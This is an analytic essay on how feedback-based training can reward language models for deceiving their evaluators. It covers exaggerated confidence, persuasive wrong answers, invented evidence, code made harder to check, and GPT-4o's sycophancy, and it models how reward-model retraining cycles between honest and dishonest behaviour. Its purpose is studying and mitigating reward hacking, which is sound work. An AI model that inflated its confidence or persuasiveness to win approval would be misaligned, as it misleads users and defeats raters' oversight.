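When senders report on a scale instead of choosing between two marks, partial honesty takes the form of exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) studies a sender who knows a state t between 0 and 1 and reports a number. The sender wants the receiver to believe that t is higher than it is, but the sender's loss from lying grows at an increasing rate with the lie's distance from the truth. The receiver is fully rational and knows how senders behave, unlike the credulous investors in Kartik's earlier work with Ottaviani and Squintani.

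Almost every sender exaggerates, even when lying is costly. The receiver expects inflated reports and subtracts the inflation, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is. The receiver can still tell low and middling senders apart, because each reports a different number. But reports have a maximum, and many senders near the top all report it. The receiver therefore cannot tell every sender apart, however high the cost of lying, although reports come close to the truth as that cost becomes very large.

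Suppose a policy's chance of being correct is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and its target is for the evaluator's estimate to be 10 points too high. Its loss from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, and its penalty for lying grows with the square of the gap between its claim and its true chance, with equal weight on both. In Kartik's equilibrium, a policy with a 50% chance claims 60%, and the evaluator reads the claim as 50%. Policies with a chance above about 86% all claim 100%, and the evaluator estimates that each is 93% likely to be correct. If the penalty for lying doubles, typical inflation falls to 5 points and only policies with a chance above about 93% all claim 100%.

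This evaluator can decode the claims, but a user who took them literally would be misled, as the credulous investors were. The model also assumes a penalty that depends on how far the report is from what the sender knows. Checking a single answer shows only whether it was right or wrong, so it can't distinguish a ten-point exaggeration from bad luck.

### Biases that keep returning

An evaluator that rewards familiar signals correctly may still respond badly to a new one. In *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication* (1995), Krakauer and Johnstone studied this possibility by simulating the evolution of signals with artificial neural networks. They wanted to reconcile two views of deceit. Some biologists expected it to last because receivers lag behind signalers in an arms race, while others expected it to be short-lived because receivers can learn to attend to signals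 that are too costly to fake.

A network gives some response to every possible input, including signals that no sender has yet produced. It may respond more strongly to one of these than to any signal in use, and selection can't correct such a hidden preference until a sender exploits it. Krakauer and Johnstone let signals and receivers' responses evolve together, with and without a cost of signaling.

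When signaling was free, receivers quickly evolved to ignore signals, as the evaluator does at c = 0. This left senders fewer hidden preferences to exploit. When signals were costly, receivers obtained some honest information, but senders repeatedly found ways to exploit them. Each bias disappeared soon after senders began to use it, but selection and random drift kept producing new ones. Deceit therefore depended on some honesty, since a receiver that ignores all signals can't be exploited through them.

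Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected to a group of simulations that explained ornaments and symmetrical patterns through hidden preferences. They argued that very simple networks with few units may not behave like real animals' recognition systems in the ways that matter, and that a preference for symmetry might come from how researchers had set up the simulations. They accepted that more sophisticated networks capture known properties of real vision.

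The objection weakens the simulations as evidence about peahens. It matters less for the result about free signals, which follows from the incentives whatever the receiver is made of. Reward models are themselves neural networks, so they may well have hidden preferences too. But they are much larger than the networks of 1995, and those simulations can't show how quickly new biases would appear in them or how much harm each would do.

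### What could play the part of the cost in training

Spot checks with penalties are the most direct candidate. Kartik mentions random audits of taxpayers as one source of lying costs, and the audit in the running example applies that idea to training. Reaching c = 1 requires a fine of 10 if the checks catch one wrong confident answer in ten, and a fine of 50 if they catch one in fifty. The average penalty is the same, but the rarer checks make the reward much noisier. The standard deviation of the penalty on a single wrong answer rises from 3 to 7, while payments lie between 0 and 1. The same checks can also supply the labels for refitting the evaluator.

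Kartik's other sources of lying costs have looser counterparts. One source is the effort of falsifying evidence, such as doctoring a company's accounts. A developer could require each confident answer to come with a derivation or a working program, which is harder to produce for a wrong answer. Some signals are impossible to fake, such as a complete formal proof of the statement being made. Chisausky and colleagues warn that few signals are truly unfakeable, because most reveal the quality of interest only indirectly. Passing an incomplete set of tests is also only indirect evidence that a program is correct.

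Another source in Kartik's list is people's aversion to lying, whose nearest counterpart in training is the drift penalty. In the running example with c = 0 and β = 0.2, about 83% of wrong answers are marked confident with a perfectly adapting evaluator, versus about 90% with the fixed one. Adaptation adds little here because the rewards for hedged and confident answers fall together, so the gap between them stays near 0.6.

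Even a well-enforced penalty achieves less when the policy is unsure which of its answers are correct. Suppose its chance of being correct is spread evenly between 20% and 100%, which keeps overall accuracy at 0.6. With a fully adapted evaluator, the rewards for confident and hedged answers always differ by 0.4, and the policy marks an answer confident when its chance of being correct is above 1 − 0.4/c. At c = 1, the threshold is 60%, so confident answers are correct 80% of the time and hedged ones 40%. At c = 2, confident answers are correct 90% of the time, but the policy hedges three-quarters of its answers, and half of those are correct.

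## Whether raters and labels expose deception

In the preceding examples, the adapting evaluator learned the truth about every answer it had scored, but a real reward model learns only from the raters' labels. If the raters missed an error, the retraining data labels it as a success.

### Errors that cost the evaluator nothing

Parents lose fitness by feeding healthy chicks whether or not they notice the mistake, so selection can make a population better at telling healthy chicks from others even if no parent recognises a false call. A reward model incurs no such loss and depends on a rater to catch the error. A rater who believed a wrong answer will seldom find out, because the consequences, if any, usually fall on somebody else.

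Suppose the policy in the running example marks every answer as confident, and 60% are correct. Raters accept every correct answer and accept a wrong one with probability f. The retrained evaluator then gives a reward equal to the share of answers that raters accept, which is 0.6 + 0.4f.

| Chance that raters accept a wrong answer (f) | True accuracy | Payment after retraining | Audit cost needed before the policy hedges anything |
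|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

If training makes the policy more persuasive, so that f rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the next retraining raises the reward from 0.72 to 0.80. The evaluator then responds more strongly to a signal that has become no more accurate, which is the opposite of what the discounting argument predicts.

The last column assumes that the same raters carry out the audit and that a hedged answer earns nothing. Raters who accept half of all wrong answers also miss half of the errors they inspect. Their mistakes therefore increase the reward for false confidence and also reduce its expected penalty from c to (1 − f)c.

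A higher reward for every answer doesn't by itself push the policy towards persuasion. But suppose the policy can write in a plain style, in which raters miss 30% of errors, or in a persuasive style, in which they miss 50%. If its accuracy is 60% either way, persuasive answers get labels that are 0.08 higher on average. An evaluator retrained on those labels learns to give persuasive answers that extra reward, which, with a drift penalty of β = 0.2, multiplies the odds of the persuasive style by about 1.5. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar chain for models that agree with their users too readily, in which the preference data tilts the reward and the tilted reward shifts the model's behavior.

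### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong outputs before and after this kind of training. They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, based on the QuALITY reading-comprehension dataset, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other, based on the APPS programming dataset, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could write and run their own tests.

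The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. They assessed outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether a model had been through the training. Correct judgments earned them more money.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The other was a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the dataset's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

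| Training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change under the general reward model as −1.8 points, while approval rose by 9.4.

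The programming figures in the last column are close to the two values of f in the calculation above. Labels from these judges would have raised the reward that the retrained evaluator gives in the running example from about 0.72 to 0.79. Wen and colleagues trained each policy against a fixed reward and did not refit the evaluator to the judgments they collected, so their study gives evidence about how f can change, but the effect of retraining has to be inferred.

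The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and defended one answer throughout, while the starting model sometimes switched answers partway through. The trained programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people look for first. For one problem, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

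People made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

More raters wouldn't necessarily have helped either. If three raters each accept a wrong answer with probability 0.3, the majority accepts it 22% of the time. But if the probability is 0.7, about what it was for questions under the general reward model, the majority accepts it 78% of the time. Both figures assume that the raters' mistakes are independent, which they aren't if all the raters fall for the same invented statistic.

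Developers can also remove raters who contradict themselves, which addresses a different fault in the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. In two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Raters deceived by an answer may still be consistent, so this filter would keep them.

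### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that the question-answering model had rarely received enough of the passage to answer. The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o, another language model, classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

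If a policy can't learn to be right and its evaluator can't reward it for being right, training can improve almost nothing except how persuasively the policy argues. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer policy model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original pattern.

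Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of Chandna and colleagues' critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

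The second part of the reply describes a real situation, but the paper had presented its setup as ordinary training, and a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the text from the model. The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that standard practice produces this effect on question answering. It weakens the programming result less. The code for that experiment cut off about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how much misleading behaviour ordinary training produces.

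The corrected run also suggests that labels don't have to be free of error. Its reward model learned from the votes of website visitors, who can be fooled, and the policy still became more accurate. The running example shows how greater accuracy can earn as much as persuasion. Switching from the plain style to the persuasive one earned 0.08. A policy that kept the plain style and raised its accuracy from 60% to 71% would earn the same, provided the evaluator could tell which answers had improved. Flawed labels are most dangerous when the policy can't easily become more accurate or the evaluator can't detect the improvement.

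### User approval as a reward

Raters may also approve of an answer because they like hearing it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

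OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on May 2. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favor agreeable answers.

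Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If flattery raises a user's rating in training, it will raise the rating in the trial too. Agreement between the training and trial ratings is then weak evidence that the answers are good.

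OpenAI still discovered the error within days. It monitored the release over a weekend, and by Sunday internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. Open complaints can contain more information than a thumbs-up because people can describe a pattern across many conversations, and readers can judge flattery addressed to someone else. But this change was conspicuous, and hundreds of millions of people could observe it. A subtle factual error in a specialised answer would attract far less attention.

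Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users went well. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and planned an optional early trial for some releases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

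Long-term satisfaction is somewhat closer to the loss that corrects an animal, because users have time to discover that advice was bad, though those who never do may stay satisfied. OpenAI published no figures for how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from this episode how large the effect of the ratings was. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless treat optimising for user feedback as a proven source of misleading behavior in commercial systems. They consider the evidence weaker for training on the judgments of hired annotators.

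### Whether people learn to discount

Raters might correct their own labels if they learned to distrust a policy's tricks. People can read a message with the sender's incentives in mind. Casella, Kartik and colleagues (2018), in *Communication in context*, tested this with a game about sharing $10. A sender made a receiver a nonbinding offer of a share of the money. If the receiver refused to play, both got $2. If the receiver played, the sender could divide the $10 in any way. In a second version, two senders made offers, and the receiver chose one of them or neither.

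In the laboratory, competition raised the average offer from $4.90 with one sender to $5.90 with two. The amounts senders handed over did not rise significantly. Receivers discounted the higher offers without dismissing them, and neither the amounts they expected nor their willingness to play rose significantly.

Casella and colleagues found that with one sender, an offer of $6 was rare and suspicious, and more than half of these offers led to no payment. With two senders, fewer than 20% of $6 offers led to no payment. The average payment after a $6 offer was then about the same as after a $5 offer with one sender, and receivers in the laboratory most often expected $5.

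This looks like the sophisticated investor who subtracts the analyst's exaggeration, but the receivers didn't learn it from being cheated. The laboratory games ran for eight rounds without feedback, and the same broad pattern appeared in the first round. People seem to have worked out how competition would affect the offers. Participants in an online version, who played once and quickly, read the offers more literally. After an offer of $6 from one of two senders, 44% of them expected exactly $6.

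The experiment is encouraging for raters who understand what the policy gains by persuading them, and a developer could tell them which tricks to expect. But an inflated offer in the experiment is easy to interpret, because everyone knows the sender would like to keep the money and the scale runs only from 0 to 10. A rater who knows that a model tends to exaggerate still doesn't know which of its quotations are invented.

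Experience with a sender can also mislead the receiver. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) combines a computational model of deception with data from an online experiment. Receivers easily lose trust in a sender who attempts to deceive them, but a sender can build trust by consistently telling the truth and exploit it later. A rater who relies on a model's record has the same weakness if the record comes from questions that were easy to check.

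Small investors, who have real money at stake, are a less hopeful example. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) used trading data from 1993 to 2002 to study how traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded to analysts' recommendations. Analysts have reasons to be too positive, because good ratings generate trading business and please the companies being rated. The pressure is stronger when the analyst's firm also earns fees for selling the company's shares. Only 4.5% of recommendations were negative.

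Large traders, mostly institutions, allowed for this. They did not buy unusually heavily after a "buy" recommendation, and they sold after a "hold". Small traders, mostly individuals, bought after a "buy" and did nothing unusual after a "hold", as though the recommendations could be taken literally. Large traders, but not small ones, also discounted recommendations more when the analyst's firm had a stake in the company's share sales. Taking the recommendations at face value lost money.

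Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani assumed this same mixture of credulous and sophisticated investors. The credulous ones persisted even though prices are public and the losses were their own, which is more important for training. Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest that large institutions learn more easily because they specialise, make similar decisions repeatedly and get more frequent feedback. Their study can't show that any one investor failed to learn, because they inferred who was trading from trade size and did not follow individuals over time. Competition didn't solve the problem either, since recommendations from analysts with a conflict of interest were more inflated for stocks that more analysts covered.

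A rater may judge many answers, which provides the repetition. But without feedback on which judgments were wrong, repetition mainly makes the rater faster. In this respect raters resemble the small investors, though unlike the investors they don't bear the losses.

### Adjusting the votes from outside

If raters don't discount a feature themselves, someone else can discount it statistically. LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced such an adjustment for its ranking of models, which is based on visitors' votes. Long or heavily formatted answers tended to win those votes.

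Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and chooses the strengths that best predict the votes. The adjusted ranking adds a term for style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))),

where z measures how the two answers differ in style and γ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. For length, z starts from the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Other terms count headings, bold text and lists.

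Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). Emoji made almost no difference, but very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4.

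A developer could make the same adjustment in training by fitting a reward model with a separate term for style and omitting that term when scoring the policy. In the running example of two writing styles, this would remove the premium of 0.08.

Li and colleagues' adjustment would remove the premium for a persuasive style even if that style made the answers better. We can't tell from votes alone how much of a feature's advantage comes from better answers. They acknowledge that a worked explanation of a reasoning problem may make an answer both longer and more often correct, and that their adjustment can't separate the two effects. They hoped to do so with randomised trials. For instance, randomly adding empty padding to some answers would measure how much length affects votes when it adds no content.

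The adjustment also covers only features someone has thought to measure. The terms for tone came eight months after those for length and formatting. Neither set would correct for an invented quotation of ordinary length and tone. The adjustment also doesn't change the votes, so a reward model fitted to them in the usual way would still learn to prefer long and cheerful answers.

Such adjustments are now routine on rankings of this kind. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its other six rankings, which cover web development and the generation and editing of images and video, have only one version. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, but like Arena's style control, these adjustments don't measure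 whether an answer is true.

### Where correct labels can come from

Accurate labels are easiest to get for tasks that a program can check. Wen and colleagues also trained their models with rewards for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the programming task, people's confidence also matched the outputs' correctness better. On the reading task, the reward covered the chosen answer but not the argument for it. The arguments remained unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. Checking only the final answer therefore does little to encourage honest or useful explanations.

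Expert audits can cover work that no program can check. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answers. The programming dataset had an average of 34 tests per problem, while hurried judges in the pilot study wrote 2.4. Labels of this quality cost too much to collect for every answer, but a sample can correct the average reward. Suppose f is 0.5 in the running example, so raters accept 80% of answers. Experts recheck 400 of the accepted answers and find about 100 errors, so about 75% are correct. The developer can multiply 0.80 by 0.75 to recover the true accuracy of 0.60, give or take about two percentage points.

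A sample is much worse at finding a rare trick. If 1% of accepted answers contain an invented source, the 400 audited answers will include about four of them. That may be enough for an alert expert to recognise the pattern, but too few to estimate how the trick affects the raters. The audit also measures f for the current policy, and the next round of training may change it. Experts who pick suspicious-looking answers to audit will find more errors per hour but miss the errors that look least suspicious.

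Detectors that read a model's internal activity still depend on human judgment, because showing that they work requires correctly labeled examples. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to insert flaws into programs. It did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

Delayed outcomes can expose errors that neither raters nor experts could see at the time, such as when a program fails in use, a forecast turns out wrong, or a recommended share loses value. Scoring rules such as the Brier score can use these results directly, but someone has to record each outcome and match it to the original answer. A developer who retrains every week, as Anthropic and Meta did, would complete about 13 rounds before a three-month outcome arrived. That outcome could still correct the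 reward for a trick that the policy had kept using, but the evaluator would have rewarded the trick in every round until then.

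## Whether repeated retraining settles, cycles or gets worse

Even if the developer labels the policy's new answers without error after every round and refits the evaluator before the next, the evaluator is trained on answers that an earlier policy wrote. The policy then changes in response to the new rewards, which may no longer suit it. Over many rounds, the policy and evaluator may settle or cycle indefinitely, or the answers may end up worse than they were at the start.

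### A cycle in the running example

In this version of the running example, the audit cost is c = 0.75 and there is no drift penalty. The policy marks wrong answers confident whenever the gap between the two payments is larger than 0.75. In each round, the policy trains until it does as well as it can under the current payments. The developer then refits the evaluator, either on the latest answers alone or on all answers so far, including the starting model's. If the policy has stopped using a mark, the evaluator keeps its last payment for that mark.

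| Round | Gap, latest data only | Gap, all data | Wrong answers marked confident (either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.707 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.779 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.719 | 0% |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 100% |

The starting rewards produce honest marks in the first round. Every confident answer in that round is correct and every hedged one is wrong, so an evaluator retrained on only the latest data gives confident answers a reward of 1 and hedged ones 0. That gap makes false confidence worthwhile, and the policy marks every answer confident. Only 60% of those answers are correct, so the next retraining lowers the reward for confidence to 0.6. Hedging still earns 0, so the gap shrinks to 0.6, which is below the audit penalty, and the policy marks answers honestly again. These two steps repeat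 forever.

The evaluator's rewards always match the previous policy instead of the current one. It gives confident answers a reward of 1 when only 60% of them are correct, and a reward of 0.6 when all of them are correct.

Averaged over the whole cycle, the policy marks half of its wrong answers confident, which happens to match the mixed equilibrium at this audit cost. At c = 0.9, the cycle still averages 50%, although the equilibrium share is only 17%. Raising the audit cost from just above 0.6 to just below 1 therefore doesn't lower the average under this schedule. If the audit cost is above 1, the marks become honest and stay honest. If it is below 0.6, the policy ends up marking every answer confident.

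When all the data is kept, the gap approaches 0.75 and the payments settle near 0.75 and 0, as in the mixed equilibrium. The policy is dishonest in about half of the rounds. At c = 0.9 it would be dishonest in about 17%, so the audit cost matters again. This fits Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's finding that keeping past labels works better than using only the latest batch. But the policy in the example still switches between complete honesty and complete dishonesty, which can go unnoticed when the evaluator is stable.

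To compare these schedules, treat each payment as an estimate of whether the answer is correct and measure its average squared error:

| Evaluator's rule at c = 0.75 | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Pay 0.6 for every answer, ignoring the marks | 0.24 |
| Retrain on the latest data | 0.25 |
| Retrain on all data, in the long run | 0.15 |
| Keep the payments fixed at 0.89 and 0.15 | 0.02 |

Retraining on the latest data does slightly worse than ignoring the marks. The fixed rewards do far better because their gap of 0.74 keeps the policy honest, so the only remaining error is that the evaluator somewhat misjudges how accurate each mark is.

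A developer with correct labels could stop training after an honest round, but would have to use the labels to decide when to stop, because dishonest rounds earn more reward. Once the cycle has begun, the policy earns an average of 0.70 in dishonest rounds, even after penalties, and 0.36 in honest ones. A developer who kept the version with the highest reward would therefore keep a dishonest one. Nor could the developer stop if the policy needed further training for another purpose.

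### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when repeated retraining converges. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A performatively stable rule fits the data that arise while it is in use at least as well as any other rule would, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Some problems have no stable rule. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and each prediction is as wrong as possible. Always predicting ½ would also be wrong every time, but its squared error would be a quarter as large.

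Their main theorem gives a condition that rules out such cycles:

ε < γ/L.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit. For the loss that retraining minimises, γ is the minimum upward curvature and L limits how quickly the slope can change. If the condition holds, each retraining shrinks the distance to a unique stable rule to at most εL/γ times its previous value. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is missing.

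When an evaluator estimates a single average by least squares, γ and L are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, meaning that a one-point change in the estimate must move the true average by less than one point. The running example violates this badly, because moving the gap from 0.74 to 0.76 reduces the accuracy of confident answers from 100% to 60%.

A drift penalty makes the policy respond more gradually. If the developer restarts the policy from the starting model each round, uses β = 0.2 and refits the evaluator on the latest answers, a one-point change in the gap moves the accuracy of confident answers by at most half a point. The share of wrong answers marked confident is 17% in the first round, then 34%, 26% and 29%, and it settles at 28%. Below about β = 0.1, the policy overreacts again and the share doesn't settle. With β = 0.05, it ends up alternating between about 1% and 97%.

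At β = 0.2 retraining settles on less honest marks than the original payments would have produced if the developer had never changed them:

| | Wrong answers marked confident | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 0.871 |
| Original payments kept fixed | 17% | 0.897 |
| After retraining settles | 28% | 0.842 |

Unlike the fixed evaluator's rewards, the retrained evaluator's are accurate. But the honest marks in the first round led the evaluator to widen the gap between its rewards, which encouraged more false confidence. Retraining can therefore settle on marks that are worse than they could be, just as the search engine's fixed-point ranking was worse than the one it could commit to.

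Perdomo and colleagues call a rule performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. They prove that stable and optimal rules lie close together when the data respond weakly to the rule and the loss function is strongly curved. This is reassuring for a developer whose policy barely reacts to the evaluator, but that developer already had less reason to worry.

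The guarantees are hard to apply to real reward models. With finite data, the number of samples the theorem requires each round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Neural networks also lack the curvature the theorem assumes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. It may still converge in such cases, but the only way to find out is to try it.

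Retraining can also converge when the evaluator cannot be right. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, notes that the theorem does not require the problem to be realizable, so it can hold even when no rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly. A reward model that cannot represent what makes an answer good may still settle, and developers could easily mistake that for success.

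The policy can also cause cycles. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) model an agent that learns from feedback whose underlying pattern never changes. The agent's model of that feedback is too simple to distinguish approval from accuracy. Depending on the rewards, its flattery either persists or comes and goes in a two-step cycle. They report that experiments with six families of language models matched these predictions. But their agent chooses each action by consulting a fitted model of the feedback, which an ordinary policy update doesn't do, so the result applies only loosely to the training loop. Still, it means that oscillation during training is not enough to show that retraining the evaluator caused it.

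### Which side adapts faster

In the cycle above, the policy adapted completely between one retraining and the next. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show how much the two sides' relative speeds of adaptation matter. They study a decision-maker that classifies people, such as a bank or an email provider, and people who change their behavior to get a better result. Earlier research on this problem, known as strategic classification, assumed that the decision-maker moves first.

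Zrnic and colleagues argue that the slower side is the leader, because the faster side has time to respond fully before the slower one moves again. If an email provider leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers do best to write whatever gets past that filter. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, each new message will mostly face a filter that has already reacted to it, so spammers do best to anticipate that reaction. Ride-sharing drivers have similarly anticipated a pricing algorithm's reaction by logging off together, waiting for fares to rise, and logging back on.

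According to their theorem, a decision-maker that adapts slowly reaches the equilibrium in which it leads, while one that adapts quickly reaches the equilibrium in which the people it classifies lead. The theorem assumes that one side adapts much faster than the other and that the slower side learns from what happens after the faster side has responded.

A reward model that developers retrain weekly changes slowly compared with a policy that changes at every update, so the evaluator is in the leader's position. A leader would choose rewards by checking how the policy behaves after training on them. It might try a gap of 0.74, then one of 0.76, and keep the first. Simply refitting the reward model to the latest answers wastes this advantage, because it selects the rewards that would have suited answers already collected. In the running example, the cycle occurs because the evaluator updates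 slowly, as a leader does, but chooses rewards in response to past answers, as a follower does.

If the developer refits the evaluator after every small change in the policy, false confidence becomes less rewarding as soon as it begins to spread, so the policy doesn't overshoot. At c = 0.75, with no drift penalty, the share of wrong answers marked confident then settles at the mixed equilibrium of 50%. Faster retraining prevents the cycle but doesn't reduce the average amount of false confidence.

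To do better, the policy would have to lead by committing to honest marks, which would spare it the penalties. Zrnic and colleagues find that both sides prefer the people being scored to lead when those people want the highest possible score and the decision-maker uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Both sides can also gain in the running example. If the policy leads and chooses fully honest marks, it earns 0.600 and the evaluator makes no errors. Under the fixed payments of 0.89 and 0.15, it earns 0.594 and the evaluator's squared error is 0.016.

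Biologists use the term "Red King effect" for cases in which the slower-evolving of two species gains from its slowness. These cases usually involve a partnership that benefits both species, though each would do better with the larger share. The faster species adapts to the current behavior of the slower one, and may evolve to accept a smaller share before the slower one has changed much. Whether slowness is an advantage depends on the payoffs and on where the two populations start.

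In the running example, a slow evaluator has a similar benefit, but only for a while. Suppose each retraining moves its payments 1% of the way towards the values that the latest labels support. At c = 0.75, the marks then stay honest for 14 rounds instead of one. The gap passes 0.75 before the fifteenth round, and the policy starts switching between honest and dishonest marks. Slow retraining keeps the marks honest for longer because it keeps the payments near their starting values, which happened to work. If those values had encouraged false confidence, slow retraining would have made it last longer.

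Coevolution doesn't have to settle or follow a regular cycle. Wagner showed in 2012 that when sender and receiver have completely opposed interests and signals are free, their strategies can change chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing into large ones. The signals still carried some information, although they would have carried none at equilibrium, so the absence of a stable outcome doesn't by itself make signals worthless. An evaluator and a policy both gain from correct answers, so their interests are not completely opposed. Repeated retraining might behave chaotically too, but Wagner's result doesn't show that it will.

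### A policy that ignores its effect on the evaluator

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated retraining can go wrong because policy updates don't account for how the reward model will change in response. They treat the policy as the leader because developers often train the reward model almost to completion between policy updates, so the reward model adjusts to the policy's recent outputs.

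Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the average reward minus the drift penalty, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that retraining would produce from the policy's answers. A leader would maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, the direction in which it should change is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The first term shows how the reward changes if the policy changes and the reward model stays the same. Ordinary training uses only this term. The second is what Gauthier and colleagues call the steering term. It shows how a change in the policy would alter the next reward model, and how much the policy would gain or lose from that alteration. They derive the last factor from the reward model's training loss ℒ:

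dφ*/dθ = −(∂²ℒ/∂φ²)⁻¹ · ∂²ℒ/∂φ∂θ.

The second derivative with respect to φ measures how strongly the existing data constrain the reward model, and the mixed derivative measures how strongly a change in the policy pushes the reward model to change.

The steering term amounts to an extra reward for each answer, equal to the effect of adding that answer to the reward model's training data. It is easy to work out in the running example. Suppose the evaluator pays 1 and 0 after an honest round, with c = 0.75:

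| Answer and mark | Ordinary reward | Steering term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confident | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
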